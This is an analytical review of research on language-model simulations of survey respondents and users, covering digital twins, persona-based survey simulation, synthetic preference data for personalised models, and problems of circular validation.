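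The judges in Occhipinti and colleagues' study come closest to those that produce synthetic preference data, but they rated one text at a time. If a profile lowers the judge's rating of every text by one point, the judge will still prefer the same response in any pair. Only errors that affect the two responses differently can change a label. Developers therefore have a reason to test demographic prompts group by group, but they can't work out from the study how many preference labels would be wrong.

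Wang and colleagues' work suggests that real people's profiles are mostly unnecessary for pooled labels. With the open-weight models, most of the improvement in population estimates remained when a census record or an invented persona replaced the respondent's own details. Replacing those details also protects privacy, since four demographic details and eight earlier answers were enough to single out 90% of the people in their Pew sample. Comparisons between groups improved only with the respondent's own profile, and in those comparisons the models relied too much on labels.

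Community Alignment would allow a direct test on model responses, because it records annotators' demographics and includes prompts that many of them answered. Researchers could give a judge each person's demographics, have it choose from the same responses, and compare the variance between groups in the real and simulated choices. Using one simulated annotator for every real one would give both sets of choices the same amount of chance variation.

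## Simulated individuals compared with the people they copy

A simulator could reproduce every group's average answer and still give the wrong answers for the individuals in each group. To test for this, researchers build a digital twin, a simulated respondent based on one real person's data, and compare its answers with that person's. The person first answers many questions or gives a long interview, and the researchers put this into a language model's prompt. They then ask both the person and the model further questions whose answers are not in the prompt. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, a 2026 study of a long-running survey panel, builds each persona from someone's survey history and tests it on that person's later answers.

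Even a perfect twin wouldn't match every answer, because people don't always repeat their own. Researchers therefore ask people the same questions again, often two weeks later, and divide the twin's accuracy by the share of answers people repeat. If a twin matches 68% of someone's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the twin's retest-normalised accuracy is 85%. The repeat rate is only a rough ceiling on accuracy, because when a person's answers vary, a twin can exceed it by always guessing the answer they are most likely to give.

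### High scores against people's own retest

Retest-normalised accuracy became well known through *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The paper's original version reported a score of 85% on the General Social Survey (GSS), according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Simile, a startup based on the 2024 work, later raised $100 million.

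Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life and their views on society, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered GSS questions, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. The current version of the paper, revised in 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of prompt on 150 GSS questions.

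| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Divided by retest | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Every method scores well in the third column, even giving everyone the same answer, which scores 75%. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the retest each method closes. Demographics close almost none of it, and the interview closes half. No method that gives everyone the same answer could beat the first row, so the interviews must have helped the model distinguish one person from another.

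Part of the gain came from answers that people had already given in another form. The researchers removed GSS questions that overlapped with the interview questions, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten, and information from which the model could infer the answer to roughly another four in ten. A full-time student, for example, is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Much shorter interviews might be enough, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

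Survey answers and a two-hour interview about a person's life helped the model predict their attitudes, but not their choices in economic games, such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When people played the games again, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21.

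### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues tested twins on a much wider range of new questions. They started with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each spent almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, cognitive skills, economic preferences and other traits. An earlier test of these twins reported 88% accuracy after adjusting for how consistently people answered when retested, but didn't compare the twins with simulations based only on demographics.

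The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. They preregistered the main measures and 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article. For each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 all of the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters. They also ran the model with only 14 demographic details, and separately with no personal information.

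| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. It is nonzero in the second row because some participants saw different versions of a question, which also changed the model's answers.

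The extra personal data raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, which is still weak, and made no significant difference to accuracy. If answers follow a bell curve, the twins' answers will put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 55% using demographics and 50% by guessing. People's inconsistency can't account for the weak correlation. Even if their answers correlated at only 0.5 with their answers two weeks later, a twin that matched each person's settled view exactly would have a correlation of about 0.71.

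Twins' answers also varied less than people's, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answers differed from the real averages by 0.35 human standard deviations, which makes them about as informative as a sample of ten people. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, unlike the people they copied. They reproduced the result of a classic experiment on default options but not that of a new one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data.

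The researchers also report that the twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only simulations (an average distance of 0.132) than to the real people's (0.252). They interpret this as stereotyping, but a person's answers vary from moment to moment in ways that neither simulation could predict, so two simulations can easily agree more with each other than with the person. The unchanged accuracy is stronger evidence that the additional data did little.

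Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, but the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero had the highest correlation, 0.232. Replacing the full set of answers with a summary a tenth as long worked about as well.

### How the score shapes the headline

A simulator can score well on agreement with people's answers without capturing any differences between those people. In this invented example, four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two simulators predict their answers.

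| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Exact matches | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | | | |
| Same answer for everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.92 | None |
| Right order, two points too low | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0% | 0.67 | 1 |

The first simulator scores higher on both measures of agreement, even though its four twins are identical. The second never gives the right answer but reproduces every difference between the four people. One of Peng and colleagues' studies, which asked people how much they felt a lack of control, had a similar result. Using the full set of answers instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

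Correlations can also mislead when they are calculated across questions for each person. For example, one person might rate honesty, television and gambling at 7, 4 and 2, and another at 6, 5 and 1. If both of their twins answer 6, 4 and 2, each twin's answers correlate with its own person's at 0.94 or more, because nearly everyone rates honesty above gambling. Yet the twins are identical, so they can't be used to tell how the two people differ. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated correlations this way, whereas their own correlation compares people on the same question.

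Simulations based on demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as giving everyone the average score would produce. Adding interviews and surveys raised the correlation to 0.86 and cut the error to 0.47, so those simulations captured something about individuals.

Researchers who compare simulators on a single score may also choose the wrong one. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales using 252 combinations of model, settings, prompt format and demographic detail. Combinations that did well at one of three tasks (ranking the participants, matching the spread of answers, or reproducing the correlation between the scales) often did badly at another.

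The comparison across people matters most for personalisation, but the choice of score doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues also estimated the correlation between the opinions underlying real and simulated answers to GSS questions with ordered options. It was 0.64 when the simulations used both interviews and surveys, compared with 0.76 when people answered the questions twice. Such estimates are usually somewhat higher than ordinary correlations, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.2 and 0.64.

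More likely, their questions were closer to the information in the prompt. Someone who has talked for two hours about family, work and politics, and answered other GSS questions, has revealed a lot about their remaining GSS answers, while a personality test reveals much less about whether they would share a particular article. The failure on economic games fits this explanation, since those questions were also unlike the material in the prompt. The newer model may also have helped. Because the data from the 19 studies are public, researchers could separate the two explanations by running Claude Opus 5.5 on the same twins.

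### More detail and a worse population estimate

Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products and had an AI moderator interview them. They then tried to reproduce the survey using three levels of personal detail: none, demographic personas, and demographics plus interview transcripts. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes the results.

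Simulating 996 people from their demographics produced roughly three times the error of the simplest method, which was to ask the model once for the distribution of answers in the whole population. Adding the transcripts halved the loss of variance, but the result was still worse than asking once with no personal information. Having each simulated person give probabilities instead of one answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. Reweighting the groups to match the population couldn't remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second sample of people.

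Andrew Gordon, the paper's first author, says the demographic personas failed because they collapsed onto stereotyped, most common answers. That also explains his finding that the method worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at predicting the most popular one. If 55% of every kind of person approve of a policy and each persona gives its most likely answer, all 996 personas will approve. The simulation will correctly predict majority approval but overestimate support by 45 percentage points.

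Prolific sells access to human participants, so it benefits from this conclusion. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), whose authors have a commercial interest in synthetic panels, reports a similar result. In all nine matched comparisons, a query without a persona beat panels of personas that each had to commit to an answer, but on average it did not beat personas that gave probabilities. These personas contained only four demographic details.

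The reported errors concern the population's distribution of answers, not whether each twin matched its person. The transcripts restored some of the variance in answers, but the differences between twins could still have failed to match the differences between the people they copied.

### Answering from the description

Simulations can systematically misplace the differences between people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, argue that a description determines a model's answer far more than it determines the answer of the person described, which they call over-determination. People who share a description still answer differently because of what it leaves out. A model instead gives the answer it predicts is typical of the description, relying heavily on whichever details are closest in meaning to the question.

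The researchers selected 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each person to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini using 31 of that person's survey answers: country, nine details such as age and health, and 21 ratings of personal values. Both models then answered 15 questions, one at a time, about trust, politics, immigration, religion and other subjects. The researchers used the same regression to predict the real and simulated answers from the 31 answers in each description, and tested it on people it hadn't been fitted to. They expressed the results as shares of the variance in real people's answers.

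| Part of the variance | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the description | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable from it | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The low figures in the second row are expected, because a model given only the description has no information about what it leaves out. A model that perfectly predicted the typical answer for each description would have 0.192 in the first row and zero in the second. The first row gives evidence of exaggeration, because both models' answers vary with the description two to three times as much as people's do.

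Gemini lost many of the differences among people with the same description and exaggerated the differences between descriptions. On whether most people can be trusted, the description accounted for more variance in Gemini's answers (1.21) than there was in all of the human answers. This is hard to see from the total variance, because the larger differences between descriptions offset the lost ones. Gemini's total was 87% of the human figure, and on six questions its answers varied more than people's.

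The models also gave the details different weights than people did. How much people valued nature accounted for 25% of what the regression could predict about their ratings of personal responsibility for reducing climate change, compared with 62% for GPT-5-mini's ratings. Country mattered more than valuing nature in people's ratings, but the models used it much less, perhaps because its connection to the question is less obvious.

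The simulated answers resembled a typical person's more than the actual person's. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for each description, but at only 0.28 with the matched person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.55 and 0.26. Using the same 31 details, the regression fitted to human answers reached 0.44, so the models failed to use much of the information they had. But the regression had an advantage because it had learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

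Removing details from the descriptions showed that the models relied on them. Withholding the three most influential details for each question removed about half of the variation that the descriptions had produced in GPT-5-mini's answers. When the researchers withheld only the most influential detail, the second became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions.

Noise in the human answers can't easily explain the gap alone, because it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in a typical answer. The size of the effect may still depend on the set-up. The prompt told the models to play a consumer and always listed the values just before the question, where the values might have had more influence. Both models were also small and well behind the best available in late 2026.

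Asking the models again doesn't restore the missing variation. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in 70.5% of repeated pairs, and the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the description couldn't predict. More randomness would increase the variation between runs, but it would make each twin less consistent without making it more like the person it copies. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated people already repeat their own answers less often than real people do.

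That paper's remedy is to make each simulated person more decisive by raising the model's probabilities to a power greater than one and rescaling them. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling, which raises the chance that a simulated person gives the same answer twice from 52% to 57%. Variation between people must come from another source, so the paper gives the simulated people different predispositions. The method uses no individual's survey answers, so it can make a simulated population more realistic but doesn't copy any particular person.

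### Whether detail restores the person

Simulations reproduce real individual differences better when they are given personal details relevant to the question. Given only demographics, Park and colleagues' simulations agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, which had no personal information, 75% of the time. Given interviews and surveys, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The generic simulation's answers had no momentary variation to predict, so this reversal is hard to explain unless the simulations had become more like the people they copied.

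The improvement was only partial. Demographic twins showed 70% of the standard deviation found in real people, and the richer twins showed 87%. The richer twins' attitudes to different questions were also still too closely related, with an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.12 for real people and 0.36 for demographic twins. Suchecki and Florès found the same tendency in Europe, where people's answers to 15 questions varied along almost ten independent dimensions and the models' answers along about five. Barrie and Cerina (2026) examined it across 28 models in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*.

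Further training helped, but only when the model had relevant information about each person. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% accuracy with interviews and surveys but 62.2% with demographics, barely above the 59.3% from giving everyone the most common answer.

Demographic detail makes simulated people differ from one another, but largely in the ways the model associates with their groups. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites research by Venkit and colleagues in which demographics explained about 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people respond. People also seldom mention their demographics to an assistant. In *RealCompanion*'s collection of real conversations, the demographic fields were empty in 156 of 160 cases, while the other parts of the profile were filled about three-quarters of the time.

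Researchers could test whether a twin only appears individual by comparing it with the person it copies and with a stranger of the same age, sex, education and politics. If the twin matches both equally well, it captures nothing individual beyond those traits, however detailed its description. The difference between the two match rates would measure how much the extra detail contributed.

None of these studies asked people to choose between two responses from a language model, so their results may not apply to preference data. If twins are most accurate on questions close to the data they were built from, the most useful data for a twin of an annotator would be that person's choices between similar responses. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. The same money would buy 46 comparisons at $1.30 each, and it is not yet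 known whether those comparisons would predict the person's next choice better than the interview, surveys and experiments.

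## Personalised models trained on synthetic users and tested on real ones

Digital twins often fail to copy particular people, but a developer may not need copies to train a personalised model. The model has to learn to infer someone's taste from a few clues, and the developer could train it on invented people, provided they disagree with one another. Researchers have created such people by blending reward models, writing personas, and fitting reward models to private human data.

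### Blending reward models

Zollo and colleagues made the users in PersonalLLM from ten published reward models. Each simulated user u has ten weights that sum to one, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores:

r(x, y, u) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀r₁₀(x, y)

The user chooses the response with the highest reward, so users who weight the reward models differently can disagree. Suppose there are only two reward models. The first gives response A 2 points and response B 1 point, and the second gives A 0 points and B 3 points. A user who weights the first model at 0.8 and the second at 0.2 scores A at 1.6 and B at 1.4, and chooses A. A user who weights the models equally scores A at 1 and B at 2, and chooses B.

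The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares that sum to one. A large value of its parameter, α, gives all users a similar blend of reward models, while a small value puts most of each user's weight on a single model. The main experiments set α to 0.05, which gives the average user at least 70% of the weight on one model, so a thousand users cluster around about ten tastes.

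Eight strong models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote the responses, to leave room for differences in taste. Among 1,000 blended users, one response won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead had one reward model score the responses on behalf of 500 written personas, one response won a majority on close to 90% of the prompts. Blending produces much more disagreement than the personas did, though not necessarily the kind found among real people.

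The researchers compared the blended users with Americans' answers to public opinion questions. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the users scored 0.839 for the US population, 0.834 for Democrats and 0.812 for Republicans. OpenAI's ada, a small and much older model, scored about 0.80 for both parties, so the improvement is modest. The researchers used the same simulated population for every group, so the scores do not show which users hold which opinions.

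The simulated users in PersonalLLM get their preferences from reward models, and so from whoever labelled those models' training data. Researchers can use the dataset to study how a method finds users with similar preferences, but not how traits relate to preferences, because the users have no age, country or personality.

One of the paper's experiments shows how easily a general improvement can be mistaken for personalisation. Zollo and colleagues put a few of a user's past choices in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scored its new answers with that user's reward. Showing only the responses the user had preferred worked best. But even showing rejected responses falsely labelled as preferred worked better than showing no examples, probably because stronger models had written all the responses and the small model learned from their quality.

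### Writing personas until their choices are consistent

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes its users in words. The name stands for few-shot preference optimisation, which trains a model to adapt to a person from a handful of their choices. Each training example contains several choices by one user, followed by a new prompt with two responses. The loss, which is similar to DPO's, makes the response that this user preferred more likely. Because the user changes from one example to the next, the model has to infer each user's taste from their choices rather than memorise a single taste.

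For Roleplay, the most general of the paper's tasks, a language model wrote 30 short personas for each combination of age, gender and location, 1,500 in all. GPT-4o wrote some questions that anyone might ask and others tied to a trait, such as one about retirement for older people. To vary the responses, the researchers had models list several viewpoints on each question and then answer from each one. For a question about learning to cook, one viewpoint favoured online videos and another a cooking class. Prompting this way lowered the average similarity between responses from 0.94 to 0.71, where 1 means the same meaning.

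Many choices depended on details that the short personas left out, so the researchers used GPT-4o to refine the personas. GPT-4o looked at a persona and a pair of responses, and if the persona was enough to tell which response the user would prefer, GPT-4o labelled the pair. If not, it picked a response at random and added a sentence to the persona that would lead a later judge to make the same choice. GPT-4o then relabelled the user's pairs using the finished persona, and the researchers dropped any pair whose label changed when they reversed the order of the responses.

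Refinement removed most of the variance within each person. GPT-4o's repeated choices for the same persona went from being about as predictable as a 66–34 split to as predictable as a 97–3 split. The researchers also regenerated data if users disagreed with one another too much, so they partly chose the amount of variance between people.

The link between person and preference therefore comes partly from GPT-4o's assumptions about people of a given age, gender and location, and partly from chance. Singh and colleagues plausibly argue that the random choices make the personas less stereotyped. But random choices are unrelated to each other, so they also weaken the connections between a persona's tastes. In real people, a taste in holidays may go with a taste in films, and a model needs such connections to predict a new choice from a few known ones.

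### Clustering private human comparisons

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from real choices instead. Their method, DPPrefSyn, lets an organisation that holds private preference data produce a synthetic version and reuse it without further risk to the people in the original data.

An embedding model first converts the prompt and chosen response into a list of about a thousand numbers, and does the same for the prompt and rejected response. The difference between the two lists represents what the annotator preferred. The method compresses each difference to 20 numbers and sorts the comparisons into five clusters of similar differences. For each cluster, it then fits a reward model whose output is a weighted sum of the 20 numbers.

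To produce new data, a language model writes five responses to a public prompt. The method then picks a cluster at random, favouring larger clusters, and scores the responses with that cluster's reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, unless their scores are too close.

The compression, clustering and training steps all add random noise, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. The guarantee, called differential privacy, concerns any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single comparison. For every set S of possible outputs,

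P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(output from D′ is in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 2, one comparison can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. The guarantee covers single comparisons, so it is weaker for someone who contributed a hundred of them, and personalisation needs people who contribute that many.

DPPrefSyn never uses the identity of the person who made a choice. It assumes that comparisons in the same cluster reflect similar tastes, but one person's comparisons can end up in several clusters. If someone chooses the short response from a pair today and the long one tomorrow, the differences between the chosen and rejected responses point in opposite directions and will probably fall into different clusters. Coin-toss labels would also form clusters that look like opposing tastes. Shirali and colleagues' proof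 about anonymous labels describes the same problem.

The method does well on average quality. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the synthetic pairs at ε = 2 won 56% of comparisons with the responses people had preferred, as judged by GPT-4o. A model trained on the real data without privacy protection won 39%. However, fine-tuning on the preferred synthetic responses alone had already brought the win rate to 55%, so the preference pairs added little.

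The quality of the generator therefore matters a lot. In another test, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses, two of the three trained models did worse than with private training on the real data. Gao and Yang report that their method kept its advantage when all methods used the same prompts or the same generator. They also found that several clusters worked better than one. This could be because the clusters capture different tastes, or because five reward models can fit pooled labels more flexibly than one.

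| Method | What defines a simulated user | Source of the link between person and preference |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Ten weights | Random blends of existing reward models |
| FSPO, Roleplay task | A written persona | GPT-4o's assumptions and random choices |
| DPPrefSyn | No individual users, only clusters | Patterns in anonymous human choices |

### From synthetic users to 50 people

FSPO is the only one of these methods whose paper reports having real people judge responses personalised for them. Singh and colleagues generated 1.378 million synthetic examples, about 420,000 for the Roleplay task and the rest for writing reviews in a user's style and explanations suited to a user's education. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The version of *FSPO* presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 reports a win rate of 87% with synthetic users and 70% with real ones.

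The human study used the model trained on Roleplay. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, split evenly by gender and continent. For each of nine questions, participants chose between two responses, and the model used these choices as examples. They then compared a personalised response with an unpersonalised one for 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised response 68.2% of the time when the alternative came from the original Llama model, and 72.3% of the time when it came from a version fine-tuned on the synthetic responses. The headline 70% is roughly the average of the two.

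The researchers prompted the original model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did, and made sure that both responses offered the same number of viewpoints, so neither model could win on length, formatting or number of viewpoints. The questions were easy to personalise, since they asked for recommendations, such as a podcast, and avoided politics and morality. The reported p-value is below one in a hundred million, but the test treats every answer as independent even though each participant gave 11.

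The closest synthetic equivalent to the 68.2% is FSPO's 82.6% win rate against the same Llama model on Roleplay. (The rate rose to 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user, almost as high as when it was given the true persona.) Equally good responses would each win half the time, so FSPO's advantage was about 33 points with synthetic users and 18 with people, just over half as large.

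It is less clear how much of that advantage came from personalisation. The synthetic-user tests included a model trained on the same preferences, pooled, with no information about the user. It beat the original Llama 72.4% of the time, so most of FSPO's advantage over Llama on Roleplay didn't require personalisation. The human study didn't include the pooled model, so participants may have preferred FSPO's responses largely because those responses were better for everyone.

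To settle this, researchers could add a control in which each participant sees one response based on their own nine choices and another based on a stranger's. Both would come from the same trained model, so only what it had inferred about the participant could explain a consistent preference for the first.

Singh and colleagues have other evidence that FSPO can learn from individual choices. On PRISM, it predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. That test applied FSPO to real preference data, so it is stronger evidence for the training method than for the use of synthetic users.

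### Personalising from real conversations

Most people will never answer nine questions to set up an assistant, so developers would like to learn about them from their ordinary conversations. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested how well models extract lasting attributes of the user from past conversations, select the ones relevant to a new prompt, and use them in a response. The dataset covers 50 real users and 550 conversations. Three paid annotators made 5,949 judgments about extracted attributes, 11,919 about relevance and 1,101 about responses.

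The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the synthetic ones from three datasets made for personalisation research. Llama-3.3-70B extracted attributes from both, and the annotators decided whether each made sense. They judged an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations to be problematic.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the doubtful attributes by cause. Of these, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16%, the model had confused the task with the person. When a user asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant with five years of marketing experience, the model attributed that experience to the user. Some errors may also come from the data, because WildChat identifies users only by internet address, and people who share a connection can look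 like one person.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' judgments to flag problematic attributes. It caught 93% of them, and 59% of the attributes it flagged were problematic. In a small test on 250 attributes, sending the flagged ones back for revision raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

For the relevance stage, the researchers paired users' attributes with 41 new prompts and asked whether each attribute should affect the answer. Each annotator marked about 20% of the pairs as relevant, while the language models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

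Training helped models select the relevant user attributes, while better prompts hardly helped. Of every 100 attributes, about 18 were relevant according to the annotators' majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected about 40, of which 15 were relevant. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained by reinforcement learning to match the majority, selected about 20, of which 12 were relevant. The Qwen model missed more relevant attributes than Claude did, but it selected far fewer irrelevant ones.

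In the final stage, Zhang, Liu and August gave five models only the attributes that most annotators had judged relevant, so mistakes in earlier stages couldn't affect the result. The annotators compared each personalised response with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference. They judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than the generic ones. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that personalisation made most responses worse. The average rating was 3.18, barely above neutral.

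Language models gave higher ratings, averaging between 3.41 and 4.02. Some rated responses higher when they explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, for example by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made little difference to the human annotators' ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned attributes least often in its own responses and rated other models' responses lower for doing so. Across the five models, those that mentioned attributes more often when writing also rewarded such mentions more when judging.

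The researchers tried to fix this by training several small reward models on the human ratings, but at this stage the attempt failed. The models' scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, no better than the best language models used as judges. Disagreement among the annotators doesn't fully explain the low correlation. Their ratings correlated with one another at about 0.33, which implies that a perfect predictor of their shared opinion would correlate at about 0.77 with the three-person average. The lack of data may explain more, since the annotators rated only 367 combinations of response and attribute.

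The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers. They could tell whether a response suited someone who programs in Java, but not whether that particular programmer would have liked it. In the FSPO study, people first made choices designed to reveal their tastes, then judged responses for themselves. The two results are therefore compatible. A few direct choices may be a better basis for personalisation than attributes a model extracts from old conversations.

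### Why synthetic users are easier

Real conversations are difficult partly because people write less predictably than models do. HumanLM measured this by using Qwen3-8B to calculate the probability of each word in real Reddit comments and in comments by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's comments were about as predictable as Qwen's own, although different companies had built the two models. The real comments were less predictable and spread over a much wider range. In response to a post about politics and social media ruining people's lives, the models agreed or disagreed for a few similar reasons. Real people also mocked the poster, or objected that many people aren't in a position to ignore politics.

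The team then trained a model to write comments as users would, once on 10,000 synthetic comments and once on about 10,000 real ones. The reward measured how similar in meaning the model's comment was to the user's. This reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data. Some of the difference may arise because the highest achievable reward is lower for real comments, since nobody could predict exactly which comment a person will write. But a developer who saw only the synthetic result would have concluded that the method worked.

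Using real data doesn't guarantee variety. Zhang, Liu and August measured how much users' extracted attributes differed from one another. Unfiltered WildChat scored 0.66, within the synthetic datasets' range of 0.65 to 0.71. Many WildChat users talked only about coding. A 5,000-user subset that the researchers selected for variety scored 0.74.

### When a model writes both the rule and the test

Some datasets give simulated users the traits that PersonalLLM leaves out, but use a language model to assign preferences based on those traits. Testing whether a model can predict the preferences from the traits is then circular validation, because a high score may only show that the models link traits to preferences in the same way.

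In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around the Big Five personality traits. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,200 preferences with matching questions, 120 for the high end and 120 for the low end of each trait. For example, one highly extraverted user enjoys live music only in the standing area near the stage. The matching question is how to get tickets for a festival, and the correct one of the four answers is to buy a pass for the front of the crowd. Models labelled the traits that each preference and answer expressed, and GPT-4o-mini removed items whose preference didn't fit the assigned trait.

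The test gives a model five of a user's preferences on other topics and asks it to predict the user's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 38% of the time with no preferences, 62% with preferences from mixed traits, and 99% with preferences that expressed the same trait as the answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can already reason from personality, and that finding the right preferences in a long history is the harder problem. They trained a search tool to look for preferences that express the same trait, which raised a small model's accuracy from 30% to 43%.

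Gemini wrote the rule that connects extraversion with standing near the stage, so its 99% shows that it can recognise and apply that rule. The human check doesn't show whether extraverted people really prefer to stand there. Fifteen annotators took a personality test, saw only items that matched their dominant trait, and approved of the intended answer 91% of the time. But introverts never rated the extraverts' items, and if they had approved of the same answers just as often, the trait wouldn't predict which answer people prefer. Researchers could test the link by giving every annotator items from both ends of each trait, with the stated preference removed.

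In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün studied fairness using preferences that a model wrote from simulated people's profiles. Their dataset, the 10th Village, has 5,000 simulated villagers with personality scores and with ages, genders, education and incomes that follow US census figures. Llama 3 received each villager's profile and ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or quarrelling with friends. For each problem, it wrote one option the villager would choose and one they would reject. The researchers trained Llama 3 on the resulting 50,000 pairs with DPO, then had Llama 3 score how closely the answers from before and after training matched each villager's choice.

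Training helped less with social problems than with financial ones, and with social problems it helped more-educated villagers slightly more. The education effect is statistically significant, but each step up in education added only 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.015 from the lowest of nine levels to the highest. Researchers can make almost any difference significant in a simulation by adding more villagers. The paper also reports that social problems bothered villagers more than financial ones, but the coefficient in its regression table has the opposite sign.

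Berber and Oğuztüzün recognised that using Llama 3 throughout might be circular. When they removed or shuffled the villagers' profiles in the judge's prompt, the education pattern remained, so the judge is less likely to have produced the pattern from them. But the educated villagers' preferences still came from Llama 3. The researchers say future work should check the synthetic preferences against human data. Until then, the findings describe Llama 3's villagers and can only suggest what to look for in people.

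A more elaborate simulation can have the same problem. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one model turns a persona into a set of preferences and plays the user, another answers, and a third adds spelling mistakes and other noise. An answer counts as a failure if the simulated user asks a follow-up question and as a success if the conversation ends. The noise makes these users less consistent than PersonalLLM's. But a model still assigns preferences to each persona, and a real person may end a conversation because they have given up.

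Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily make the evaluation less circular, because one model can confirm another's mistake. In the relevance stage of Zhang, Liu and August's study, agreement between language models, corrected for chance, was 0.60 on average. Agreement was 0.43 between the human annotators and only 0.30 between models and humans. Models from different companies shared a standard that people did not.

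### Ranking methods with unrealistic users

Zollo and colleagues, who compare their dataset to unrealistic but useful image-recognition tasks, have a reasonable reply to these criticisms. A developer who wants to find the best of several personalisation methods only needs a simulator that ranks them correctly, even if it doesn't match the population.

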